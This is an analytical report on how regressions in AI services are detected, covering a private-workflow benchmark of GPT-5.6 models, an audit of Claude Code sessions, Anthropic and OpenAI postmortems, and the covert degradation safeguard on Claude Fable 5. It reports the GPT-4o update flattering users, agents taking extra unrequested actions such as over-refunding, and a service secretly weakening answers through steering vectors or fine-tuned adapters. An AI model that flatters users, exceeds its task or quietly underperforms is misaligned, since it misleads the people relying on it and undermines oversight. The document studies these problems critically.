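*GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, by the data company Toloka, tested GPT-5.5 and two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, on 711 unpublished business workflows. In each, an AI agent reads records and company policy, then changes a database. The agent passes only if the database ends up exactly as an expert specified. Toloka ran every workflow five times per model, at two levels of reasoning effort, and weighted the six business areas equally.

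| New model | Effort | GPT-5.5 | New model's score | Change (points) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sol | Medium | 65.7% | 62.0% | −3.7 | −5.7 to −1.8 |
| Terra | Medium | 65.7% | 57.0% | −8.7 | −10.7 to −6.7 |
| Sol | Extra high | 66.2% | 62.2% | −4.0 | −5.9 to −2.1 |
| Terra | Extra high | 66.2% | 59.5% | −6.7 | −8.8 to −4.7 |

All four losses are significant after a Holm correction. Yet on public tests of AI agents, Sol beat GPT-5.5 on seven of eight, and Terra beat it on six of seven. The 11 other upgrades that Toloka checked, including the one from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, all improved on the same workflows, so the private test does not simply give new models lower scores. Toloka's scores also agree well with a public index across 17 other models, but individual models typically differ from the trend by about nine points, so this comparison would not reveal a loss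 of four to nine points.

The result is better supported for similar workflows than for other kinds of business. There are only six business areas, so a two-sided test across them cannot give a p-value below 0.031. The four comparisons gave values from 0.031 to 0.19. Sol actually improved in manufacturing.

Toloka then examined every workflow that one model passed at least four times out of five and the other at most once. Across the four comparisons, there were 123 such losses and 30 gains. Luck produces some of these, since a workflow that both models pass half the time has a 3.5% chance of looking like a loss and the same chance of looking like a gain. But luck would not produce four times as many losses as gains.

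The most common fault was taking extra actions, such as opening a second support ticket after finishing the job. In one case, the model correctly calculated that a customer was due $662 and then refunded $697. Toloka attributes two-thirds of the losses to extra actions or wrong values, but its own counts come to between 56% and 60%. The model failed to find the information it needed in only three or four cases.

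Exact marking caused some errors. Toloka found workflows that failed because notifications were in a different order or a timestamp lacked its time zone, though leaving out the five suspect workflows changed the results by at most 0.2 points. A more serious weakness, shared with the study by Xu and Wu, is that Toloka tested the models at different times. It tested GPT-5.5 in April and May and GPT-5.6 in July, so a change to OpenAI's service could explain some of the loss. Toloka also runs its own model ranking, so it has a commercial interest in showing that public benchmarks are not enough.

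Few firms have 711 workflows, but they may not need that many. Judging by the width of Toloka's intervals, a firm would need about 60 workflows, with five runs each, for an 80% chance of detecting a loss as large as Terra's at medium effort, and about 320 for one as large as Sol's. Toloka advises firms to rerun their own workflows before upgrading and to keep the old model available in case they need to switch back.

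### The audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions

A user with no fixed test can still search past work for signs of a loss. On 2 April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, complained on GitHub that Claude Code was no longer reliable enough for complex engineering. Ben Vanik analyzed the data, according to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026). He posted the full report, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). It covers 6,852 sessions between 30 January and 1 April, with 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which the model reads or edits a file or runs a command.

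None of the measures is a score for correct work. They describe how the model behaved and how its users reacted:

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 8 to 23 March |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| Changes that rewrote a whole file | 4.9% | 10.0% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 21.0 |
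| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

Vanik also estimated that the median length of the model's reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters to about 720 by late February and 600 by mid-March. Claude Code had begun hiding the reasoning in March, so he inferred its length from the length of an encrypted signature that remained in the logs. The two lengths had a correlation of 0.97 where both were visible. But McCanna points out in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* that the visible text is only a summary of the reasoning, so the character counts are uncertain.

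Cherny replied that hiding the reasoning changed only the display and had probably misled the analysis. That can't explain the drop in February, before the hiding began. He accepted that two other changes would have affected how long the model thought. The model began deciding how much to think with the launch of Opus 4.6, which he dates to 9 February, and the default effort became medium on 3 March. He said both changes were deliberate and users could reverse them. VentureBeat reports that he and a colleague denied that Anthropic had secretly weakened the model or was doing so to cope with demand.

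Over the same months, the team's own work grew from one to three sessions at a time to more than five or ten, across ten projects. The table's percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the first period and 15,000 in the second. The first period also includes the launch of Opus 4.6, so it probably mixes two models. The number of files read per edit varied widely from the start, falling from 21.8 in the last week of January to 6.3 the next week.

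Some of the report's most quoted figures are its weakest. The team wrote a script that stopped Claude from ending its turn with phrases such as "should I continue?", and the script fired 173 times from 8 March and never before then. But the team built it in response to these failures, so the earlier zero means little unless they searched the older logs for the same phrases. The report's breakdowns of the 173 add up to 149 by type and 176 by date. The report also gives an 80-fold rise in requests from February to March, but lists only 1,498 requests for 5,608 user prompts in February. Each prompt needs at least one request, so the February count is almost certainly incomplete. Claude wrote the report, and had earlier deleted most of the January logs.

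InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* finds that the symptoms closely match the three faults in Anthropic's later postmortem. The dates fit less well. Files read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, before the first of the three changes. The data ended only six days after the second change began and two weeks before the third.

The audit is good evidence that Claude Code behaved differently in this team's work and that the users had to correct it more often. It can't separate the effects of a new model, new settings and a larger workload. Rerunning twenty of the team's February tasks in March, with the effort set to high and then to medium, would have been better evidence of the cause than thousands of uncontrolled sessions.

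Vanik suggests that Anthropic could monitor how often such scripts are triggered, or how often users type "no, keep going", as an early warning across all its customers. Changes in the mix of users and tasks would also affect these rates, so Anthropic would need to compare similar kinds of work.

### Complaints as a signal

User complaints are free to collect and can cover work that no benchmark includes, but they are not always reliable. In 2024, users said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got worse, but The Decoder reports that Anthropic investigated and found no widespread problem. Willison (2025) wrote in August that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, but that this time Anthropic had confirmed 56.5 hours of degraded quality in Claude Opus 4.1. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints of spring 2026 were also justified.

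People may also complain more even when the model hasn't changed, as Willison suspected of GPT-4's users in 2023. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) calls this habituation. Complaints also spread, so a thousand people agreeing with a viral post are not a thousand independent observations. Anthropic says it struggled at first to distinguish the 2026 reports from normal variation in feedback.

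A lack of complaints doesn't mean that quality has held either, especially in automated work. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ observed that someone working with the model directly notices a drop in quality at once, while an automated process may hide it until several steps later.

Complaints are more useful if a firm records them in a fixed format, with the date, type of task and full conversation, and divides their number by the amount of work done. If the rate rises for one type of task, the firm can test that type, preferably on new tasks, since the ones people complained about are known failures. Single examples can also help the provider find the cause. When a user sent Cherny the identifiers of five bad sessions, he found that all the requests had used high effort, which meant the change in default effort could not have caused the failures. He also found that the model had done no reasoning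 on the turns where it made things up, and said that Anthropic was investigating how the model decides when to think.

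## Regressions that developers' own tests missed

Unlike their users, developers know which server handled each request, what software it was running and what their engineers had changed that day. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI have both released changes that made a service worse, and learned of the problems largely from complaints. In their incident reports, the companies explain which tests they had run and why those tests did not detect the problems.

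### Three serving bugs in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers use it through Anthropic's API or two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. In August 2025, three bugs entered this system within about three weeks. The table is based on Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

| Bug | Began | Models affected | Symptom |
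| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routing error | 5 August | Sonnet 4 (fix began 4 September) | Worse answers |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4 and 4.1 (to 28 August), Sonnet 4 (to 2 September) | Thai or Chinese characters in English text, syntax errors in code |
| Compiler bug | 25 August | Haiku 3.5 (to 4 September), Opus 3 (to 12 September), possibly Sonnet 4 | Most likely next word sometimes dropped |

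The routing error is the only one for which Anthropic published the share of requests affected. It sent ordinary requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers misdirected many more. The share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so some people had a run of bad answers while others had none. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted.

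On Bedrock the share never exceeded 0.18%, and on Vertex AI it was below 0.0004%, or fewer than one request in 250,000. A tester using Sonnet 4 through Vertex AI would almost certainly have found nothing wrong. The other two bugs affected only TPU servers behind Anthropic's own API, so Bedrock and Vertex AI customers never saw the stray Thai characters.

The compiler bug was especially hard to diagnose. When choosing each token, Anthropic's software considers only the most likely ones, which it finds by comparing numbers spread across many chips. To save time, it used an approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among very unlikely tokens. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to a rounding mismatch between two parts of the calculation,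 and in August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, which sometimes made the approximate method return completely wrong results.

That second bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. A test on a quiet server, where batches are smaller, could easily miss it. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of speed.

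### Why the evaluations showed nothing

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and releases to small groups. These checks missed the misrouting partly because it affected few requests, so its effect on average accuracy was small. The postmortem does not say how much worse the misrouted answers were, but if their accuracy was ten percentage points lower, misrouting 0.8% of requests would have lowered average accuracy by 0.08 points. A paired test with a 10% flip rate would need nearly a million items to detect that drop, by the earlier sample-size formula. Even in the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, the test would have needed about 2,400 items, all run within that hour.

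Anthropic also explains that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A benchmark that marks only the final answer gives full credit to a reply with a Thai word in the middle that a customer would notice immediately. The company was also not running its quality evaluations continuously on the live system, and a test that bypasses the live routing software can't detect a routing error.

Complaints could have filled these gaps, but Anthropic had no good way to match them with recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a seemingly routine change to request routing that day. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so they could not freely search for more examples.

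InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who wrote on Hacker News that he saw no sign of unit tests (automatic checks of small pieces of code) and that Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug only printed its results. His criticism is fair for that bug, because a program can check whether the most likely token is still among the candidates without grading any answers. The check would have caught the bug only if it covered the batch sizes that triggered it, and it would not have caught the routing error.

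### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

When complaints about Claude Code rose in March 2026, Anthropic could immediately rule out its API and servers as the cause, possibly with help from the continuous checks it had promised in 2025. This time the faults were in the products built around the model.

Anthropic's internal tests had shown that a lower default reasoning effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits, so this change, in force from 4 March to 7 April, was not really a missed regression. Anthropic judged the tradeoff worthwhile and announced it in the product, but later called it the wrong one. Most users kept the new default even after the company made the setting more visible, so its choice determined the quality most people got.

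A caching bug caused the second problem, from 26 March to 10 April. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, the software cleared old reasoning on every later turn and kept only the most recent block. The model worked with less and less of this record, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Each clearing also stopped the service from reusing stored work, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits early.

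The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, unit tests and full tests of the product, and Anthropic's own staff used it without catching the bug. Adding more benchmark tasks would not have triggered the bug, because a benchmark task normally runs without an hour's break. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One of them, a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. When it later ran its AI code reviewer on the faulty code, with access to the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

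The third change, on 16 April, was the instruction to keep replies short, which limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in its final reply unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had missed the 3% drop. Anthropic found it by removing lines of the system prompt one at a time, a procedure called ablation, and running a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed the drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

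The postmortem reports neither a margin of error for the 3% drop nor the number of evaluations in the broader set. The largest drop among many evaluations will usually overstate the true loss, although chance is a less likely explanation because the drop appeared in both models. If the 3% means three percentage points, a paired test with a 10% flip rate would need about 690 items for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, which is more than the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

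InfoQ reports that one Reddit user found the length instructions still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user wrote a script to counter them and got better results, which InfoQ treats as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the script targeted five failings at once and the user had no controlled comparison, so the improvement is weak evidence about the effect of the length limit.

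### How separate faults resembled normal variation

How these changes affected users in spring 2026 depended on their settings and habits. Someone who had set the effort to high and never left a session idle for an hour had no trouble from them until 16 April. Someone who used the default effort and took long breaks had two problems from 26 March to 7 April, one until 10 April, and none until 16 April, when a third began. BridgeMind made its claim about Opus 4.6 on 12 April, when none of the three changes was active in the current version.

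Anthropic found it hard to tell the early reports from normal variation, and a hypothetical example shows why. Suppose users file 1,000 complaints in a typical week, and the total often rises or falls by 100 as usage changes. A bug that doubles the complaints from 5% of users adds only 50, too few to notice in the total. If the company sorted complaints by software version, effort setting and idle time, it would see one group's complaints rise from 50 to 100, far more than chance would usually produce.

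The company can sort complaints this way only if it records those details with each one and recognizes that idle time is worth recording. Otherwise, the slice will be unlabelled.

### GPT-4o and the update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and validated their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. This was a change in behaviour, not a loss of knowledge or skill. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through the company's checks.

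The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that training teaches a model to increase. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably made this worse because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version while others keep the old one. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it released the model because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

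OpenAI's A/B test measured what people liked, and a flattering model can do well on that measure. A larger sample would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The testers' unease was a better signal, even though it was vague and came from few people.

OpenAI now says it will block a launch over problems with behaviour even when quantitative results are good, and it is adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised fuller release notes and an early trial for users who want to give feedback. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

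### The search for a decline in Codex

Complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, increased around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025. The Codex team saw no sign of a decline, either when using the tool itself or in its main product statistics. It assigned engineers to spend a week looking for a cause. The team's report, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), says they found several smaller faults but no single large one.

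In one search, OpenAI trained models to predict whether users kept using Codex, based on the hardware, software version, time of day and other details of their requests. This resembled the slice-finding methods described earlier, but it used data that only the provider has. The results gave some support to separate evaluations in which older hardware did slightly worse, so OpenAI took that hardware out of service.

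Another problem came from compaction. When a conversation nearly fills the model's context window, Codex has the model summarise it and start again from the summary. Evaluations showed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session increased, and a growing share of sessions used compaction. Users had also connected Codex to more outside tools. Because people were using Codex in more demanding ways, the average result could get worse without any change to the model. Rerunning a fixed benchmark would not reveal this, since its tasks stay the same.

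The team also found a bug in the software that restricts which tokens the model may produce. It sometimes made the model switch languages mid-sentence, much like Anthropic's corrupted output. OpenAI estimates that the bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions, too few to move an average score noticeably. But a program can easily check for such switches, for example by looking for Korean text in an English reply. If 0.25% of sessions contained one, a random sample of 1,200 would include at least one of those sessions about 95% of the time.

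Several other suspected causes proved harmless. The engineers reviewed more than 100 changes to the API that Codex uses and found that one had added two blank lines to the model's input, with no effect on performance. They also evaluated the web search feature and two months of changes to the prompt, and found no problems. The report gives no sample sizes for these tests, so they may have missed small losses.

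### From complaint to confirmation

The table sets the dates of complaints beside the dates on which the developers confirmed a problem.

| Service | First known fault | Complaints | Confirmation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude, 2025 | 5 August | From early August, widespread by late August | 9 September |
| Claude Code, 2026 | 4 March | From early March | 23 April |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | 24 April | Within days | Withdrawal began 28 April |
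| Codex, 2025 | Not established | From about mid-September | 31 October, for smaller faults |

OpenAI took only four days to begin withdrawing its GPT-4o update, probably because everyone received it within two days and the symptom was easy to recognise. Anthropic took five weeks in 2025 and seven in 2026. In both cases there were several faults, and each affected only some users.

Even after confirming a regression, a developer can declare it fixed too early. In *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, Anthropic declared the routing error resolved on 9 September. According to the later postmortem, the fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September, or all of Bedrock until 18 September.

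LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) says that Anthropic silently degraded the tool for seven weeks. Seven weeks did pass between the first change and the full explanation, but Anthropic announced the change in effort, so "silently" is unfair in that case. Nolan's *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (2026) is more precise. At first, the company's communications implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic later said that it had made some of the changes for users' benefit, and it admitted to all three mistakes only on 23 April. It also said that it never intentionally degrades its models, and two months later it announced deliberate limits on Claude Fable 5.

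Outsiders' figures for the size of the loss are hard to use. Nolan cites Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, whose team measured a 47% drop in code quality, but she does not explain how the team calculated it. She also cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1. Veracode compared different models, so its tests do not show whether Claude Code got worse in March.

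### Closing the gaps in the tests

Anthropic's two postmortems promise these checks:

| Year | Gap | Promised check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | Evaluations could not reliably tell working software from broken software | More sensitive evaluations |
| 2025 | Quality tests did not run continuously on the live system | Continuous tests on the live system |
| 2025 | Corrupted text reached users | Tests for unexpected characters before deployment |
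| 2025 | Engineers struggled to investigate user reports | Better tools for tracing reports without giving up privacy |
| 2026 | Many staff did not use the public version | More staff on the exact public version |
| 2026 | Tests of the new system prompt were too narrow | A broad set of tests on each model for every prompt change, with continued ablations |
| 2026 | Reviewers missed the caching bug | An AI code reviewer with access to more of the related code |
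| 2026 | Harm became clear only after release | Waiting periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might lower quality |

A more sensitive test helps detect small losses in what it already covers, such as the length limit's effect on coding. It still misses problems that arise only under conditions it never creates, such as an hour's idle time, or in behavior it doesn't measure, such as flattery. Neither postmortem gives the smallest loss the new evaluations should detect, so outsiders can't judge how much more sensitive those evaluations are.

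Moving staff to the public version would remove one difference between testing and real use, and OpenAI did the same during the Codex inquiry. But that alone would not have revealed the caching bug, because the display change suppressed it in public versions too. Developers also use feature flags, which turn a piece of software on or off for particular users. The Codex team removed more than 60 flags and was removing 80 more. Sixty independent flags allow about a billion billion combinations, so no company could test them all, and removing flags may help more than adding tests.

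A gradual rollout is a fairer test of a change than comparing complaints before and after its release. If a random half of users receive the change, news coverage and seasonal shifts in work affect both halves, so a difference in the rate of failed tasks is probably due to the change. The developer still has to measure the right thing, as OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o showed, and to look separately at groups such as people who return to old sessions.

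### Complaints without a cause and faults without complaints

Developers write postmortems only after someone has noticed a problem and the company has found a cause worth publishing, so these reports can't show what share of regressions escape notice or how often complaints are mistaken. After complaints about Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, Anthropic found no widespread problem and said it had changed neither the model nor the system that ran it (statement reproduced in Willison, 2024). The complaints may have been unfounded, but Anthropic's evaluations initially missed the real faults of 2025, so the clean test results from 2024 are only moderate evidence that nothing was wrong.

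The Codex inquiry missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Fitch traces it to a security change that OpenAI first shipped on 1 October 2025, in version 0.43.0 of the command-line tool. After the change, programs launched by Codex could run with different environment variables from those in the user's own session. These settings tell a program where to find files and other software. The fault caused no obvious error message. Fitch says it appeared only in release versions and only on computers set up in certain ways, and links it to vague reports that Codex felt slow.

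OpenAI's engineers had run evaluations on every version from 0.40 to the latest, including affected ones, without finding the fault. Their test machines may not have had the setup that triggered it. Fitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, more than three months after the release, and a fix followed the next day.

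## Degradation by design and the Claude Fable 5 case

Anthropic's two postmortems described unintended faults, but on 9 June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that deliberately made some answers less helpful without telling the user. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only a few vetted partners could use, but adds classifiers that screen requests. If a request concerned cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (training another model on Claude's output), Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

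Unlike the other safeguards, the one for "frontier LLM development" was designed to be invisible to users. Fable 5 would still answer the affected requests, but less effectively. Anthropic gave as examples building pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, and chips for machine learning. It described the safeguard on page 13 of a 319-page system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, reproduces the passage. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The launch announcement, as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, listed only the other safeguards and promised to inform users of every fallback.

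Researchers protested within hours. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic agreed late on 10 June to route flagged requests visibly to Opus 4.8, and it revised the system card the next day. On 12 June it suspended Fable 5 because of new US export controls, which were unrelated to the protests. The model returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The hidden limits therefore lasted three days at most, so outsiders had almost no time to measure their effect.

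### Three ways to weaken an answer

Anthropic named prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as examples of its methods. It did not say how it used each one or how much worse the answers became. All three can leave the model's main weights unchanged and affect only the requests that a classifier flags.

In prompt modification, the provider's software changes the text before the model reads it. It might add an instruction to keep the answer general and leave out implementation details. This needs no training, but the model might mention the extra instruction in its reply.

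A steering vector changes the model's internal calculations. Much as in the CUT unlearning method, researchers compare the model's activations for two contrasting sets of prompts, such as expert and novice answers, and take the average difference, v. While the model is answering, the software then replaces its activations, h, with

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the direction and strength of the push. The provider can change α from one request to the next.

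LoRA is the best-known form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning. The provider can load its small extra matrices only for flagged requests. In the TinyChange experiments, changes made with LoRA were the hardest to detect, even when they applied to every request.

Crude versions of such methods can cause noticeable symptoms. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and what it calls apparent distress in the model. With the launched version, apparent distress was no higher than in the unrestricted model. A user might have noticed the prototypes' failures, but a developer that watches for such symptoms can remove them before release.

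### Anthropic's case for hidden limits

Anthropic's terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but that ban mainly restrains companies that care about complying. thezvi reports that Anthropic's main targets were foreign adversaries, against whom terms of service and account bans do little. A limit built into the service applies no matter who holds the account.

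The company also gave a safety reason. If Claude speeds up other developers, they may build systems as dangerous as Anthropic's own sooner and without equally strong safeguards. Anthropic said it was uncertain how severe this risk was.

Neither reason explains why Anthropic hid the safeguard. Anthropic argued that users can probe a visible one. If every blocked request produces a notice, an attacker can reword the request hundreds of times and keep whatever gets through. The developer then has to block many harmless requests that resemble the dangerous ones. Anthropic says it deliberately did this with Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier, using a larger safety margin than in any earlier launch. A hidden safeguard gives the attacker no such feedback, so it can be narrower. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic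 as saying that hiding the safeguard had let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

On this view, hidden limits were gentler for nearly everyone, because about 99.97% of traffic would get the full model and fewer people doing harmless work would lose access to it. An attacker might still notice weak answers by running the code or comparing several models. But someone who has never seen the unrestricted model's work on a hard training problem has little idea what is missing.

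### The critics' case

A narrow classifier still makes mistakes, and users can't report the ones they can't see. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, describes training models to rank search results for his small travel app. If Claude gave him bad advice on that work, he could not tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden limit had applied. Visible mistakes are easier to correct. A writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" on 10 June and was moved to Opus 4.8, but the same question soon got a normal answer.

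People whose requests are never flagged can also lose trust. thezvi argues that if 0.03% of queries trigger a limit but users worry about one on 3% of queries, the worry can do more harm than the limit. He thinks a visible safeguard that triggers ten times as often would be less disruptive. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes Interconnects, called a model that gets less intelligent without telling him "categorically misaligned". Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that under Anthropic's own constitution, Claude should be open about any way in which it is not helping fully. Training the model to follow that rule achieves little if the surrounding software breaks the rule.

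Safety research was also at risk. People who study how models learn, or how to make them safer, often build training pipelines and modify models, so their requests can resemble those of a competing lab. A refusal would delay them, but a subtly weakened answer could introduce an error into an experiment they then publish. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a broader objection from Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI. He argued that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others, which would increase the imbalance of power without stopping the frontier from advancing.

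In reply to some of the anger, thezvi correctly notes that every AI company suppresses some outputs in ways that users can't see, often through training. But such training applies to every copy of the model, so outsiders can study it with ordinary tests, which is harder to do with a limit that depends on a secret classifier. Anthropic's point about probing is sound, but its estimate of the harm counted only flagged requests and left out all the other users who had reason to wonder whether their requests had been flagged.

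### The price of visibility

When Anthropic reversed the policy, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Any increase may have been small or brief. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists frontier development among the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, refers instead to low volumes of false positives. A category with few requests can have few false positives but still have a high false positive rate. Anthropic gives no figures for the rates or the volumes.

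The company now charges for refusals in this category, partly to make large-scale probing more expensive. The charge alone is a weak deterrent, because 10,000 probes of 500 tokens each would cost $50 at Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens.

Anthropic has since applied visible limits to Opus 5.5. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, similar classifiers flag requests for a small set of frontier development tasks, and Opus 5.5 passes those requests to Opus 5.

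### What 0.03% of traffic means for detection

As noted earlier, even if the model had failed every affected request, its average score over all traffic would have fallen by at most 0.03 points. With a 10% flip rate, the earlier sample-size formula gives about 6.9 million requests for a paired test to detect a drop of 0.03 points. If the safeguard lowered accuracy on the affected requests by 20 points, the average would fall by 0.006 points and the test would need about 170 million requests.

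Even including an affected request in a sample takes many draws. The chance that n random requests include at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ

which reaches 95% at about 10,000 requests. Finding one is also different from recognising it. A single weakened answer would sit among hundreds of ordinary mistakes if the model normally gets even 3% of requests wrong. And only Anthropic can draw at random from its whole traffic, since an outside tester sees only the requests that the tester or its partners send.

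The concentration in a few organisations makes an outside search even harder. If exactly 0.1% of organisations were affected, a random sample of 100 would have about a 10% chance of including one, and it would take a sample of about 3,000 to raise that chance to 95%. But the limits could affect a large share of an affected organisation's requests. If that 0.1% of organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, about 30% of their requests would be affected. If they were heavy users and sent 1% of all traffic, about 3% would be.

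A tester who knows the target needs far fewer requests. If a set of tasks about training pipelines always triggered the safeguard and accuracy fell by 20 points, a paired test would need fewer than 50 tasks, even with a 30% flip rate. A 10-point drop would take about 190.

It is harder to find something to compare the answers with. Fable 5 had the hidden limits from its first day, so no earlier unrestricted scores existed, and few outsiders could use Mythos 5. A tester could instead write two versions of each task that require the same skill. For example, one might ask for help running language model training across thousands of chips, and the other might ask the same for a weather simulation. If Fable 5 did worse on the first version and Opus 4.8 did equally well on both, a hidden limit would be a plausible explanation. This works only if the classifier flags just one of the versions, which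 the tester can't check directly.

Such a test would also reveal little about any single answer. Sayash Kapoor, one of the critics of the 2023 study of GPT-4, objected that when Fable 5 failed a task, evaluators could not tell whether the model had failed or Anthropic had intervened. The problem is especially serious for evaluators measuring how well a model can do AI research, because the hidden safeguard would lower its scores on those tasks. They would then underestimate what the same weights could do for someone with unrestricted access.

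### How visible fallbacks complicated benchmarks

Making the limits visible only partly addressed Kapoor's objection. Evaluators could now tell when another model had answered, but they still had to decide how to score those answers. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 automatically answered flagged requests. Through the API, the default was a refusal, so the same question could receive credit in the apps but none through the API.

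Vals AI, a company that tests models, published scores under both rules. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, from the newsletter The Batch, gives these results for Fable 5:

| Test | Opus 4.8 answers refused items | Refusals count as failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vals Index (aggregate) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

Under the stricter rule, Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond, while its overall index score fell by 0.22 points. If the index is a plain weighted average, GPQA Diamond accounts for at most about 0.6% of the weight. A customer who chose a model by its index score would not have learned that Fable 5 declined to answer a large share of science questions.

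Artificial Analysis kept the fallback answers in its scores. About 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions, went to Opus 4.8. This blended score is a fair guide to what users of Anthropic's apps receive, but not to what Fable 5 itself can do.

Scoring the two models' work separately only partly solves the problem, because they worked on different tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 had taken over. The gap may reflect the difficulty of the tasks as well as the change of model. The figures are also hard to reconcile. If the safeguards had diverted 35% of the tasks, as The Batch reports, the combined pass rate would be about 21.0%, but the reported rate is 22.0%.

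Anthropic tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on the same tasks, so it could measure the effect. On SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% and Fable 5 scored 80%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 command-line tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. Fable 5 handed 20.9% of its attempts on that test to Opus 4.8 partway through.

If Fable 5 matched Mythos 5 on its other attempts, the loss on the diverted ones was about 18 points (3.7 divided by 0.209). That is much larger than the 5.3-point gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on the whole test. Mythos 5 may have an unusually large lead on the diverted tasks, or changing models partway through may itself lower the score. Chance could also explain some of the discrepancy, since the standard error of the 3.7-point difference may be as high as 2.3 points with 445 attempts per model.

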